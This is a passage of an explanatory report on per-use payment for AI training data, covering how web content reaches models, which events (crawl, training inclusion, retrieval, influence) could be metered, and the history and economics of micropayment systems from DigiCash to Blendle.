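# Paying for AI training data per use, and what the record of micropayments says about it

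## What does it mean to pay for AI training data per use?

Paying for AI training data per use means giving the people whose writing, pictures, music or other work went into an AI system a small sum each time the system uses that work. The usual alternatives are a single upfront payment or, far more often, no payment. Training data is the material a developer uses to set a model's internal numbers. For a large language model, it can include billions of documents, most of them web pages written for other reasons. The people who made the material are its contributors. A work's rights holder is whoever can legally license it, often a publisher or record label, so money for a use does not automatically reach the contributor.

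For music royalties, the obvious use to count is each time a radio station plays a song. A document passes through several stages on its way into an AI model, so a payment scheme has to choose which stage counts as a use.

### How a work reaches a model

A developer first collects training data by sending out crawlers, programs that fetch web pages one after another, or by downloading an archive that someone else has crawled. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of generative AI training, describes one widely used archive, Common Crawl, which holds more than 250 billion pages from 17 years of crawling. Developers also license collections, use their own customers' data and, in some cases, copy whole books from pirate libraries.

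Most of the pages a crawler collects are never used to train a model, because many are exact duplicates and others fail quality filters. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a training collection drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, reports that 184.9 billion documents contained 41.4 billion distinct ones. Many of the rest were presumably the same page, fetched again. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion web documents remained after applying rules that remove very short pages, highly repetitive pages and pages in languages other than English.

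Developers then strip menus, buttons and "like" counters from the remaining pages. This sometimes also removes the line that names the author or owner, which makes it harder to pay that person later. Finally, developers mix several collections and give some more weight than others. For instance, they may sample Wikipedia more heavily than ordinary pages, so that the model trains on the same article several times.

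In training, the model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and the training program compares the prediction with the real token. The program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of numbers to make the right token more likely next time. Every article changes the same numbers, and the finished model has no labels linking numbers to sources, although models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. Models are also usually trained more than once. For example, Meta published the numbers that make up its Llama 3 models, and the companies Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further into models of their own.

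A work can also contribute to an answer through retrieval, in which the system fetches a document while it is answering a question. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of someone asking Anthropic's assistant Claude which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes a few search queries, a search engine runs them, and the system gives the model the full text of the top articles to use in its answer. This doesn't change the model's numbers. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between training data, which determines a model's numbers, and input context, which the model reads while answering.

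### Four events a meter could count

The easiest event to count is a crawl, in which a program fetches a page, because the website's own server receives the request. But the number of crawls is a poor measure of how much a page is used afterward. *Making AI search smarter*, a July 2026 post by Conroy for the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, points out that a crawler might fetch a page once and thousands of answers then cite it, or fetch it repeatedly without using it. By Cloudflare's figures, more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots re-fetches pages that have not changed. A developer can also train on a page without visiting the site, by downloading Common Crawl's archive.

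Inclusion in a training run comes closest to the plain meaning of "using training data", and the developer holds the evidence of it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run that outsiders can audit. The model trained on 400 billion tokens, with no document repeated and the order determined entirely by one starting number, so anyone with the recipe can work out what went in. But the run used only 0.89 of each source, leaving out roughly a tenth of the collected material. The developers also left in near-duplicates shared between two of their sources, so one article could count twice under two entries. Commercial services do not disclose their training data, as Wührl and colleagues observe, so outsiders cannot work out what went into their models.

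Retrievals are recorded too, in the logs of the company that runs the AI service. The count goes up by one each time the system fetches a document for an answer.

Unlike the others, influence is not recorded in any log. It is an estimate of how far an output depended on a given item in the training data, and producing such estimates is called attribution. Researchers, attribution companies and collecting societies (organisations that license many rights holders' works together) have all called for payment on this basis, but Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer can game it.

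Industry documents have begun to separate these events, but only partly. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a format in which websites can post their terms for AI companies. It has one payment type for each crawl, another for each time content goes into training, and a third, "use", for each time content contributes to an AI-generated output. The third plainly covers retrieval and arguably covers influence too, although each would need a different method of measurement.

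A simple case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a newspaper posts an article and a developer's crawler fetches it once. The article passes the filters, and the model trains on it once, in a single training run. Over the next year, the developer's chatbot retrieves the article for 1,000 answers.

| What counts as a use | Number of uses | Does it concern training? |
|---|---|---|
| A crawl | 1 | Perhaps; the same fetch can feed training, a search index or both |
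| Inclusion in a training run | 1 | Yes |
| Retrieval for an answer | 1,000 | No |
| Influence on an output | No whole number; an estimated share, usually tiny, of each output | Yes |

The thousand retrievals do not depend on training, since a model that had never trained on the article could retrieve it just as often. Influence extends even to answers for which the system retrieved nothing, so if the chatbot answers ten million questions in the year, someone must estimate the article's share in all ten million answers.

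These counts can change independently. If the crawler comes back twenty times and the filters then discard the article, the newspaper has twenty crawls and no other uses. If the developer keeps its copy and trains a second model on it, the training count rises to two with no new crawl. Contributors can't always tell from a label which count applies. One of Cloudflare's "Pay Per Use" experiments, which Conroy describes, pays publishers when their content appears in an AI company's search results, which is payment for retrieval.

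### From a count to a payment

Some arrangements don't require counting uses. With a lump sum, the developer pays a fixed fee for a whole collection, usually for a set period, no matter how often it uses any one item. Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?* describes the market as now moving away from flat fees. Large publishers, at least, have many agreements of various kinds. IT Brief New Zealand reported Cloudflare's figure of more than 50 major content licences between publishers and AI platforms in a single year.

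The most literal kind of per-use payment is a price per event. If the price is *p* and *n* events are counted, the contributor receives *p* × *n*. One example in the RSL specification sets the price at $0.015 per crawl. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) found systems that charge by the page, by the volume of data or by subscription, and some that let groups of websites bargain together.

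In a revenue pool, the developer first sets aside a share of its revenue, then divides it in proportion to the counts. If the chatbot in the example made ten million retrievals in all, the article's 1,000 would earn one ten-thousandth of the pool. If everyone's retrievals doubled while revenue stayed flat, a price per event would double the developer's bill, but a pool would leave every payment unchanged. A pool therefore limits what the developer owes to a share of its revenue, and contributors bear the risk that uses of their work grow faster than that revenue.

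A pool can also pay creators without counting uses. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models one that splits the creators' share equally among contributors, then a variant that weights each share by how much the creator's data improves the AI. Zhang, in *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, argues for dividing revenue according to each provider's influence on the output. In Zhang's example, a user brings in $10, one provider's data had a 20% influence on that user's output, and the provider receives $10 × 0.2 = $2. Taken literally, that rule would pay out the entire $10 whenever the providers' influence scores added up to one, so a working version would have to fix the providers' overall share first.

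A levy is a charge imposed by law, typically on a product or a company's revenue, and the buyer owes it whether or not it used any particular work. Many countries have long put levies on blank tapes and copying machines. An organization then has to divide the proceeds, and it may use counts, surveys or a fixed formula.

### Micropayments and meters

Proposals to pay per use are often called "micropayments", and micropayments have a poor track record. In *The case against micropayments* (2003), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko defined a micropayment system narrowly, as one in which value changes hands at the moment of each transaction. That excludes electricity metering, where the meter records tiny transactions and the supplier bills for them together at the end of a period. Odlyzko called such arrangements "accounted systems"; a plainer name is metered billing.

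Almost every proposal for paying AI's contributors is metered billing in this sense. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a form of metered billing that closely resembles buying each page on the spot. A crawler asks for a page, the server replies with a price and the web's old and little-used status code 402, "Payment Required", and the crawler repeats its request with an agreement to pay. No money moves at that point. Cloudflare logs the event, later adds up these events, charges the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the publisher. In the trial version, the operator pays one fee at the end of each day, according to *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* by Allen, Whiteside and colleagues.

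At least one planned service is an exception, because it would use micropayments as Odlyzko defines them. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, July 2026) describes a Cloudflare service through which software would pay for each request as it makes it. Payments would be in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, and the developers aim to settle each one in under a second.

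The distinction matters because the best-known objection to tiny payments, which the computer scientist Nick Szabo developed in the 1990s, is that buyers must spend effort deciding whether each purchase is worth its price. A company that receives one bill a day may avoid much of that effort. But Odlyzko thought some of the arguments against micropayments also applied to metered systems, and he expected subscriptions to matter more than either.

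### Why pay per use at all?

Supporters of per-use payment point out that nobody knows, when training begins, which data will matter. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) describes an extreme case in which 1% of the data accounts for all of the generated content. A flat price per item would then overpay nearly everyone and badly underpay the few whose work was in demand. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, a marketplace that charges AI companies for content, told Digiday that a flat fee for access "does not work at all" because each piece has a different value. Panigrahi sells an alternative to flat fees, but his point about unequal value is hard to dispute.

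Payment could also continue after training ends. A model may earn money for as long as people use it, but a contributor paid a one-off fee has no claim on that income. A posted price could also change who gets paid, because it needs no negotiation. Cloudflare argues that a deal with an AI company currently depends on knowing the right person and negotiating one-to-one, which is hopeless for a site without scale or leverage. Small contributors might still be hard to pay. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that it would be impossible to locate the owners of casual writing such as internet reviews. The picture agency Getty Images replied to claims of this kind that licences for content at scale are already on sale.

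Some opponents of paying per use think developers owe nothing, because they believe copyright law's fair use exception covers training. Others think a single licence fee is enough. A fee paid in advance has the advantage of being certain, and it saves both sides the cost of counting uses.

Each choice of which event to count also tends to preserve only some of the advantages that supporters cite. Payment for inclusion in training is tied directly to training, but it arrives once per run, so it is nearly a lump sum. Payment for retrieval continues for years and follows demand, but an article that the model has learned so well that it never needs to fetch it would earn nothing. Payment for influence would be tied to training and continue after it, but influence can't be read from a log as the other two can. Whether per-use payment for training data can work depends on whether anyone can count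 the right kind of use for less than the payments are worth, and on whether AI companies will accept small charges that most online readers refused.

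## Why do buyers resist very small payments?

Buyers might refuse tiny payments partly because processing them can cost more than the payments are worth. In the 1990s, engineers treated this as the main obstacle and tried to remove it. In MilliCent, a system from the Digital Equipment Corporation, readers would occasionally pay a broker a larger sum for digital "scrip", which they could spend in tiny amounts as they browsed. Szabo thought the engineers were working on the wrong problem, because buyers would still have to make the effort of deciding whether to pay, even if processing were free.

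### Szabo's argument

In *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments* (1996), Szabo first considered how buyers check their bills. Suppose someone buys 2,000 web pages in a month. If the seller sends only a total, the buyer saves time but can't spot what Szabo called "salami frauds", which are false or inflated charges spread over many customers, each too small to notice. The buyer also can't see which habits are expensive enough to cut back. A statement listing all 2,000 purchases would show all this, but hardly anyone would read it, so the fraud would still go unnoticed.

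Szabo gave the example of electricity bills, some of which record use in steps of 100 watt-hours, about one cent's worth at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Yet few customers work out which appliances aren't worth the cost, or whether to heat with gas instead. Szabo thought they could save a few dollars this way but would earn the money faster by taking on extra work. They can leave the bill unchecked partly because they trust the electricity company. With a less reliable supplier, they might have to recalculate it themselves.

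Three years later, in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, Szabo assumed that the payment system itself cost nothing and found three remaining costs for the customer, all of them mental.

Customers don't know exactly what they will earn next month or what they will want to buy. Szabo thought a bigger danger than running out of money was that many small purchases would use up what they would rather have spent on something else. A flat fee works like insurance against this, because the seller takes on the risk that the customer will use a lot.

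Customers must also judge what they are buying. Szabo borrowed the economist Yoram Barzel's example of a shopper who wants an apple that tastes good but can only see its colour, and so uses colour as a rough guide to taste. Web articles are harder to judge, because a reader who has to pay before opening the page sees almost nothing. A preview helps, but a more accurate one takes longer to read.

Even a customer with a fixed budget and perfect knowledge of the product has to decide whether to buy it. That means comparing it with everything else the money could buy, and people often don't know what they want until they see it.

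Szabo suggested measuring this effort by the wages a person gives up while thinking. Someone who earns $18 an hour earns half a cent per second, so four seconds spent considering an article cost two cents. That triples the real price of a one-cent article, but the same two cents add only about 2% to the price of a 99-cent song. Cheaper computers don't reduce this cost, so it sets a lower limit on the prices worth charging separately.

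Szabo then ranked four kinds of price by how much thought they demand. Haggling demands the most, followed by a posted price that varies (for instance with how busy a network is), a fixed price for each small unit, and a flat fee for a large amount. He saw companies moving toward prices that demand less thought. AT&T was advertising phone calls at a steady 15 cents a minute against Sprint's ten cents, which came with a variable rate. It was betting that callers would give up deep discounts to know what a minute cost.

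A fixed unit price helps only if the units are similar. Minutes of phone time are interchangeable, but articles may be useful or worthless, so a reader charged a cent for each must still judge them one by one. Techdirt's *Error 402* (2024) similarly says that people mostly know what they will get when they pay for electricity, because the light turns on.

Neither paper measures a mental cost, and Szabo called his own arguments "intuitive". Much of his evidence is that phone and internet companies were moving toward flat fees, but they also had reason to cut billing costs. He cites estimates that billing made up as much as half the cost of a long-distance call. Sellers bear that cost, and better technology could reduce it.

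### Shirky on the anxiety of buying

Clay Shirky, who taught interactive telecommunications at New York University, put the argument more bluntly in *The Case Against Micropayments* (2000). In a passage quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2006), he says that the anxiety in a purchase comes from "the very act of deciding", however easy the payment. People ask whether the next drink is worth the next dollar, so a reader who has happily paid for nine articles must decide again about the tenth. Shirky thought no design could remove this effort, because people would approve a purchase without thinking only if it were free.

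That last step goes too far, because people do spend money without thinking about it, as when they turn on a light. Noise Between Stations' *Thoughts On Micropayments*, a reply to Shirky, gives the example of a favourite coffee shop, where regular customers decided long ago that the coffee was worth the price and don't reconsider it with every cup. Habit can therefore reduce the effort of deciding, at least when the next purchase is much like the last. But the reply also concedes that customers would go elsewhere if the shop charged separately for the napkin, the milk and the sugar.

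Shirky named three older ways of selling things too cheap to price individually, in a passage that Evhead (2000) also quotes: aggregation, subscription and subsidy. A newspaper uses aggregation when it sells its business and sports pages together. With a subscription, the reader pays for every issue in advance, and with a subsidy, advertisers pay. A subscriber decides whether to pay perhaps once a year, and the reader of a free website never has to make that decision.

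Subsidy became the web's main business model, but this doesn't prove that Shirky was right about why. *MilliCent* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) offers a simpler explanation. Readers disliked advertisements too, but publishers chose the business model, and advertising worked without readers' cooperation. Micropayments required readers to open an account, keep money in it and approve purchases. Publishers also knew advertising well from print and television. If this explanation is correct, publishers might have chosen advertising even if readers had only slightly minded paying, so the web's history is weak evidence of how much the mental effort of small payments deterred readers.

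### Why sellers prefer bundles

Odlyzko argued in 2003 that sellers, too, would lose interest in micropayments. The advances that make micropayments cheap also let credit and debit cards handle ever smaller sums, leaving fewer sales that need a micropayment system. Many such systems promised anonymity, but sellers want to know who is buying so they can charge accordingly. And when an extra copy costs almost nothing to supply, sellers gain by encouraging heavy use, which a charge for each use discourages.

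Sellers can also earn more from a bundle than from its parts. Odlyzko (2000), in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, shows this with two customers and two websites. Here are the same numbers with articles in place of websites and cents in place of dollars, showing the most each reader would pay:

| Reader | Election report | Match report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
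| Alice | 15 cents | 25 cents | 40 cents |
| Bob | 20 cents | 10 cents | 30 cents |

If the publisher sells the articles separately, it earns the most by charging 15 cents for the election report, which both readers will pay, and 25 cents for the match report, which only Alice will pay. It takes in 30 + 25 = 55 cents. If it sells the two together for 30 cents, both readers buy and it takes in 60 cents. Bob also gets the match report, which he would not have bought at 25 cents.

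The bundle works because Alice values the match report more than Bob does, while Bob values the election report more than Alice does. Their totals are therefore closer together than their valuations of the match report. Suppose instead that Alice valued the election report at 20 cents and Bob valued it at 15. Separate sales would still bring in 55 cents. But the pair would now be worth 45 cents to Alice and 25 to Bob, so the publisher could make at most 50 cents from a bundle. Bundling can therefore bring in less than separate sales when the same people value everything highly.

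Differences in taste tend to average out as a bundle grows. In *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997) consider 20 items, each worth between nothing and $1 to a given customer. How much a customer values one item is unrelated to how much they value the others. The best price for a single item is 50 cents, which half the customers will pay, so separate sales bring in an average of $5 per customer. The bundle is worth $10 to the average customer, and about 94% would buy it at $8, bringing in roughly $7.50 per customer.

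Bundling is more profitable only when copies are cheap, because a bundle includes many items that a given customer doesn't want. If supplying one copy costs *c* dollars, an item sold alone at its best price earns an average profit of (1 − *c*)²/4 per customer. In a very large bundle, the seller can collect nearly the average value of each item, 50 cents, but must supply every item, so the profit is about 1/2 − *c* per item. The bundle earns more when *c* is below about 41 cents. If each customer wants only a tenth of the items, the threshold falls below five cents, which is still far more than an extra copy of a web page costs.

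This calculation holds even if customers don't find decisions tiring. Bakos and Brynjolfsson found that when copies are cheap enough, bundling earns more than selling items separately, even if transactions cost nothing. Better payment technology makes it practical to sell single articles without making it the most profitable choice.

They also identified cases where charging by use makes sense. One is a service that costs something to supply, such as computing time. Another is a market where heavy users value each item more than light users do, as a professional trader might with financial news. A seller with only a few items also gets less from bundling, since there is less to average out. This last case matters for small creators because the model has a single seller who owns everything in the bundle, and a cartoonist with one comic would have to find partners first.

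### What the experiments found

Telephone companies ran some of the earliest large tests of whether people would pay more to avoid being charged for each use. By the 1970s, most Americans had paid a flat monthly fee for local calls for over half a century. The Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network, then offered some customers a choice, usually of three plans. The cheapest included a few local calls and charged high fees for the rest, while the most expensive was a flat rate for unlimited local calls. Odlyzko reports that most customers kept the flat rate, including typically over 60% of those who made almost no calls and had the most to gain by switching.

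The result is hard to dismiss because these were real customers paying real bills. But they already had a flat rate, and some may have kept it because it was familiar. Investigators found three main reasons for preferring a flat rate. People wanted protection from a sudden large bill, for instance if a son came home from college and talked to his girlfriend around the clock. They overestimated how much they used the phone. And on a metered plan they worried about whether each call was worth the money. Odlyzko thinks the fear of a large bill mattered most. That fear corresponds to Szabo's uncertainty about money, while the worry over each call is closer to what Shirky meant. Overestimating usage is a mistake that better information might correct.

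Participants in Berkeley's Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX) could see immediately how much they had used and could change their pricing plan every week. In some phases, they could choose a flat fee instead of metered pricing, and on average they were willing to pay considerably more for the flat fee than they paid when metered. Ignorance of their own usage is therefore unlikely to fully explain their preference for a flat fee.

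Another phase of INDEX measured how much people downloaded at different prices. During one free week, the 56 participants downloaded an average of 193 megabytes each, more than a typical home modem user downloaded in three months. For the next six weeks, they paid between a tenth of a cent and 20 cents per megabyte. Odlyzko obtained the raw data and found that average weekly downloads fell to 143 megabytes at prices up to one cent, and to 64 megabytes at prices between one and two cents. Raising the price further made much less difference. Even at two cents, 200 megabytes would have cost only $4 a week, so Odlyzko attributed the drop to a psychological dislike of metering.

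Odlyzko may be right, but the data don't clearly support him. If any charge at all put people off, usage should have fallen most between free and the lowest prices, but it fell most between the two lowest price bands. Each figure averages only about 14 person-weeks, and he calls the experimental error substantial. The free week also came first, so participants may have used it to download things they would otherwise have fetched later. Most of the INDEX researchers drew the opposite lesson from their data, that charging by usage would be better for both internet providers and users.

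The best-known commercial case is AOL, the American internet provider, which replaced hourly charges with a flat monthly fee of $19.95 in the fall of 1996. The hourly charge had been its subscribers' biggest complaint. One member told the company's head, Steve Case, that AOL was cheating her. When Case checked her usage and told her she would pay more under the flat fee, she said she didn't care. Subscribers spent an average of 14 minutes a day online in the third quarter of 1996, before the switch, and 40 minutes a day a year later.

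Odlyzko compares this with France, where home users paid by the minute and spent 16 minutes a day online in January 2000, when AOL's subscribers spent about an hour. This suggests that metering reduced French use. But French use almost doubled between September 1996 and September 1997, from 8 minutes to 15, with no switch to flat fees, so some of AOL's first-year growth may have come from the web getting more interesting. Ordinary economics also predicts that people will stay online longer when an extra hour is free. The usage figures show that metering reduces use, but the subscriber who preferred to pay more is better evidence that people dislike being metered.

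Use can also start to fall before anyone pays. Britain's state telephone service began charging for local calls in 1920. Calls per line fell by about a third, starting before the charges took effect. Odlyzko later offered a rule of thumb that moving from metered to flat pricing raises use by 50 to 200 percent.

In all these cases, people were buying phone calls or internet access, where one unit is much like the next. They hardly needed the effort Szabo describes of judging the product, so the experiments can't show how much that effort would add to people's reluctance to pay for articles.

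A trial called PEAK is a closer comparison, because it sold reading matter. In the mid- to late 1990s, several scholarly publishers tried various payment schemes for scientific, technical and medical literature. Elsevier, the main publisher involved, concluded that as soon as it charged by the article, there was "an inhibition on use" or a worry about exceeding a budget, and it decided to aim for flat fees with unlimited use. Odlyzko quotes this conclusion without usage figures, and Elsevier had commercial reasons to prefer selling its whole collection. Still, the mention of budgets suggests that metering can discourage reading even when the reader's employer or library pays.

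### Do the replies address the mental cost?

The cartoonist Scott McCloud was the best-known defender of micropayments. In 2003, he charged 25 cents for each instalment of an online comic, *The Right Number*, through a new payment company called BitPass. *Comics and Convergence Part Four* (Jenkins, 2006) describes how customers entered their credit card details once to buy the digital equivalent of a debit card, which they could then spend quickly on participating sites. McCloud sat on BitPass's board of advisers and owned stock in the company.

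BitPass customers didn't have to type in their card details for every purchase, but they still had to decide whether each instalment was worth a quarter. McCloud's earlier writing was mostly about practical obstacles like typing in card details. Wick (2009), in *Webcomics’ Identity Crisis, Part IV*, lists the reasons McCloud gave in 2000 for why people wouldn't pay for web content: slow connections wasted their time, the quality was low, paying was a hassle and the price was wrong. McCloud later calculated that another cartoonist could have made a profit of $73,000 by charging readers 25 cents a month. Wick points out that this assumed no readers would leave. He thought even half a cent would drive many of them away, though he admitted he was judging from his own miserliness.

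In 2003 Shirky wrote a second essay, aimed at BitPass, in which he called free content "an epochal change, to which micropayments are a pointless response", as quoted in ClickZ's *Past Is No Prologue for Micropayments*. McCloud gave a better reply this time, that readers can get news and sports scores anywhere, but only Scott McCloud can make a Scott McCloud comic. This addresses part of the mental effort of buying, because readers who know and like an artist can more easily judge what they will get. Szabo had made a similar point in 1999, when he suggested that authors with strong reputations could act as their own brands.

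But an artist has to build that reputation first, probably by giving work away, and Wick expected readers to revolt when the work stopped being free. Readers who pay willingly may also prefer to pay later, for something else. When McCloud (2009) invited comments on a newer payment system in *Landing on a Dime?*, one reader reported buying books, prints and T-shirts from about a dozen web cartoonists. That reader had never paid to read a comic for the first time, and thought uncertainty was the reason.

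McCloud also noted that Mac owners, about 1% of computer users, had just bought 10 million songs in four months (quoted in Blue Sky on Mars' *Misunderstanding Micropayments*, 2003). This shows that people will pay for something they could get free, if it is cheap and easy enough to buy. It is weaker evidence that they will pay a cent or two for an article, because people often know a song before they buy it and play it many times afterward, and the effort of a few seconds' thought is small compared with the song's price.

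Later replies relied on Bitcoin. Its creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, wrote in 2009 that banks' overhead costs made micropayments impossible. But according to DSHR's Blog, the average Bitcoin transaction fee reached $60 in April 2021 and was about $3.56 that September. The Lightning Network, a payment system built on top of Bitcoin, has since made very small transfers fast and cheap. Nusinoff, who founded a company that sells Lightning-based micropayments, argues in *Nick Szabo Was Wrong* that this removes Szabo's objection.

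Nusinoff claims that Szabo was mainly talking about utilities such as bandwidth and storage, rather than things people enjoy. But Szabo's 1999 paper also discusses a plan to pay website owners for every click on their content, and objects that readers can't judge a page before paying for it. Nusinoff's sales figures are a stronger argument. People bought $4.4 billion worth of ringtones in 2005, at about 99 cents each, and now spend nearly $68 billion on small purchases online, many of them in games. People will clearly make a small purchase when they want the item enough, but these sales happened without Lightning and mostly at prices well above a cent. Game players also often pay with tokens they bought in bulk, which is a form of the bundling that Shirky expected to win.

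A later Bitcoin Magazine article, *Szabo's Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, concedes that Lightning doesn't solve the problem, because Szabo had already assumed that the technical costs were zero. In a 2007 follow-up that Nusinoff quotes, Szabo wrote that micropayments might work if someone found a way for users to enter their budget and preferences with little enough effort, but moving money faster doesn't reduce that effort.

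## Which small-payment systems failed, and which lasted?

Starting in the mid-1990s, many companies tried to get people to pay small sums for things online, and most of them closed or changed their business. Over the same years, other businesses took in billions of dollars through charges of a dollar or less, some only a tiny fraction of a cent.

### Digital money that few people could spend

The cryptographer David Chaum founded DigiCash around 1990 to create online cash. Its eCash system let people spend digital coins without revealing their identity to the seller, and sellers could set any price. To try it, customers of its only American bank, Mark Twain Bank in St. Louis, had to open a deposit account there, according to American Banker's *The Tech Scene*. American Banker's *Electronic Commerce* (1998) reports that after three years the bank had 5,000 eCash customers, who held less than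 $100,000 in total, an average of under $20 each. The bank's new owner ended the trial in September 1998, and DigiCash soon filed for bankruptcy protection.

American Banker's *Digicash Idea Finds New Life in More Flexible eCash* reports that the pilots in various countries had 30,000 active accounts and 300 merchants. Some banks kept their pilots small on purpose, so these numbers understate potential demand. But an executive at Mark Twain Bank's new owner said the demand wasn't there, because people already felt safe using credit cards online. DigiCash also offered privacy, but few buyers seem to have wanted it enough to open another account.

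MilliCent aimed at much smaller payments, from a few dollars down to a tenth of a cent. *The Millicent Protocol for Inexpensive Electronic Commerce*, by Glassman, Manasse and colleagues, explains that the customer's software exchanged scrip bought from a broker for scrip that only one seller would accept. That seller's computer could check the scrip without contacting a bank, and an early version could check about 1,000 payments per second. The technology was cheap enough, but *The Nuts and Bolts of Micropayments* (2017), a survey of payment systems, mentions only a brief American trial in 1997. The South China Morning Post described a pilot in several European markets. Trials like these can't show whether readers disliked the prices or never came across a seller that took scrip.

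Every new form of money has this second problem, because buyers don't want it until sellers accept it, and sellers don't want it until buyers have it. Two payment cards from the same period show its effect. *Micropayments* (McGrath, 2006), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a trial of the Mondex card in New York in 1997 and 1998. The card, which stored money on a chip, never caught on. Shops had to install new equipment to accept it, and customers had to keep loading it and found it hard to tell how much money was left.

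Hong Kong's Octopus card also stored money on a chip and also launched in 1997. By 2006 people were using it nine million times a day, for an average of about one U.S. dollar. A group of transport companies issued the card, so commuters already carried it for trains and buses when shops began to accept it. This explains the difference better than competition from credit cards does, since Hong Kong had 1.9 bank cards per person in 2004, compared with 2.8 in the United States.

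### How Peppercoin combined small charges

By 2003, newer companies were building on credit cards instead of trying to replace them. Processing a card payment cost around 25 cents, so they spread that cost over many purchases. BitPass, which sold McCloud's 25-cent comics, did this with prepaid accounts. It closed in 2007.

Peppercoin, founded by the MIT cryptographers Ron Rivest and Silvio Micali, processed only a random sample of purchases. MIT Technology Review's *The Web's New Currency* (2003) gives the example of an item that costs 10 cents. The buyer's software sends the seller a digital token, which works like a signed cheque, and the seller delivers the item. Peppercoin processes about one token in 100, chosen at random, and pays the seller 100 times the price, or $10, for that token. The seller gets nothing for the other 99 but still receives an average of 10 cents per sale.

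This works only if neither side can influence which tokens win. In the scheme from *Micropayments Revisited* (Rivest and Micali, 2002), the seller's computer digitally signs each token and then scrambles the result into a long number. A token wins if the last digits of that number match a value set in advance. The buyer can't predict which tokens will win without forging the seller's signature. The seller can't keep re-signing a token until it wins, because each token has only one valid signature, which Peppercoin can check.

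In an earlier version of the idea, an unlucky buyer might have owed $20 after two one-cent purchases. Rivest and Micali fixed this by numbering each buyer's tokens. Suppose a buyer makes a series of 10-cent purchases, and the 40th and 170th tokens win. Peppercoin first charges the buyer $4 for 40 purchases, then $13 for the next 130. It pays $10 to a seller each time. Peppercoin is $3 short in this case, but such differences average out over many buyers, and no buyer pays for more than they bought.

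Sellers bear some risk, because one who makes 1,000 of these sales should receive $100 but could easily end up with $70 or $130. At 100,000 sales, the typical error falls to about 3%. The method therefore suited large sellers better than the independent musicians and cartoonists who most needed cheap payments.

Peppercoin launched in December 2003, and few people used it. Russ Jones, a consultant at the payments firm Glenbrook, wrote in 2004 that buyers had to install a digital wallet, register in advance and let Peppercoin check their credit report, while sellers had to settle complaints over purchases of a few cents. He thought Peppercoin had concentrated on the wrong expense, because moving money into the system and supporting customers cost far more than processing the payments. Rivest and Micali had themselves warned in a 2002 talk that a micropayment company couldn't afford to handle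 disputes.

Within months, the company announced a new version without the random sampling. Buyers could now use a credit card as usual, with nothing to install. Peppercoin grouped each card's small purchases into one larger charge and paid sellers for exactly what they sold. In Jones's example, someone buys three 99-cent songs over five days. Separate card payments would cost the seller about 66 cents in fees, while Peppercoin would charge about 30 cents.

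This removed most of the work for buyers, but it made Peppercoin dependent on the card networks, which lose fees when anyone combines payments. Visa and MasterCard prohibited most merchants from combining payments themselves, according to *In Online World, Pocket Change Is Not Easily Spent* (Mitchell, The New York Times, 2007). The networks could also compete by cutting their own fees on small purchases, as Visa had already begun doing. Peppercoin moved into parking meters, jukeboxes and arcade games, and McGrath was still hopeful about it in 2006. A year later Chockstone, which ran customer loyalty programmes, bought the company. *Peppercoin Sold to Oregon Loyalty Software Vendor*, in American Banker, does not give the price.

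Peppercoin's history is weak evidence that people refuse to pay small sums. Buyers had to do too much before they could buy anything with its first version, and its second version had trouble with the card industry.

### Flattr and Coil removed the price

Flattr, which launched in 2010, tried to spare people from thinking about prices. Each user chose a monthly budget and paid it in advance. Websites displayed a Flattr button, and users clicked it on anything they liked. At the end of the month, Flattr divided each user's budget equally among the things that user had clicked, and deducted fees. Techdirt, which tried Flattr on its own site, gives the example of someone with a $5 budget who clicks on 100 sites. Each site gets five cents before fees. If that person clicked on only two sites, each would get $2.50.

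An extra click on Flattr cost users nothing, so they never had to decide whether an article was worth five cents. It only reduced the amount that went to the other things they had clicked on. Flattr also took one payment from each user and made one to each creator per month, so card fees didn't grow with the number of clicks. But the value of a click depended on how often the user clicked elsewhere, so a writer whose fans clicked on everything would earn very little from each of them.

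Techdirt points out that Flattr's users still had to remember to click and decide whether a site deserved a share. In 2017, Flattr switched to a browser extension that divided the money automatically according to what people read. This saved users the effort but risked paying sites they read only because they hated them. The total was the number of users times their average budget, so more clicking or reading could not increase it. People could read everything without joining, and according to *Why micropayments can't save news*, Flattr struggled to get enough of them to put money in. It closed in 2023.

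Coil paid sites automatically, without requiring clicks. Its members paid $5 a month and installed a browser extension, and Coil sent tiny amounts of money to participating sites for as long as a member stayed on the page. Some sites offered members extra material in return. Stefan Thomas, who ran Coil, said in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's Unfinished Business* (2022) that each transfer was essentially free. Coil had dealt with both the processing fees and the effort of deciding on each purchase, but it too closed in 2023. People still had to decide to join, and most of what they paid for was free anyway.

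### Blendle sold single articles

The Dutch company Blendle is a better test of whether people will pay for individual articles, because it had advantages that most earlier systems lacked. After its launch in 2014, readers could use one account to buy articles from most of the big Dutch newspapers in a well-designed app. When it came to the United States in 2016, it sold articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. In 2021, a Times story cost 19 cents and one from Vanity Fair cost 49 cents, according to *First, add no friction* (Guay, 2026). Readers could get a refund within 24 hours if they gave a reason. Blendle kept 30% of the price.

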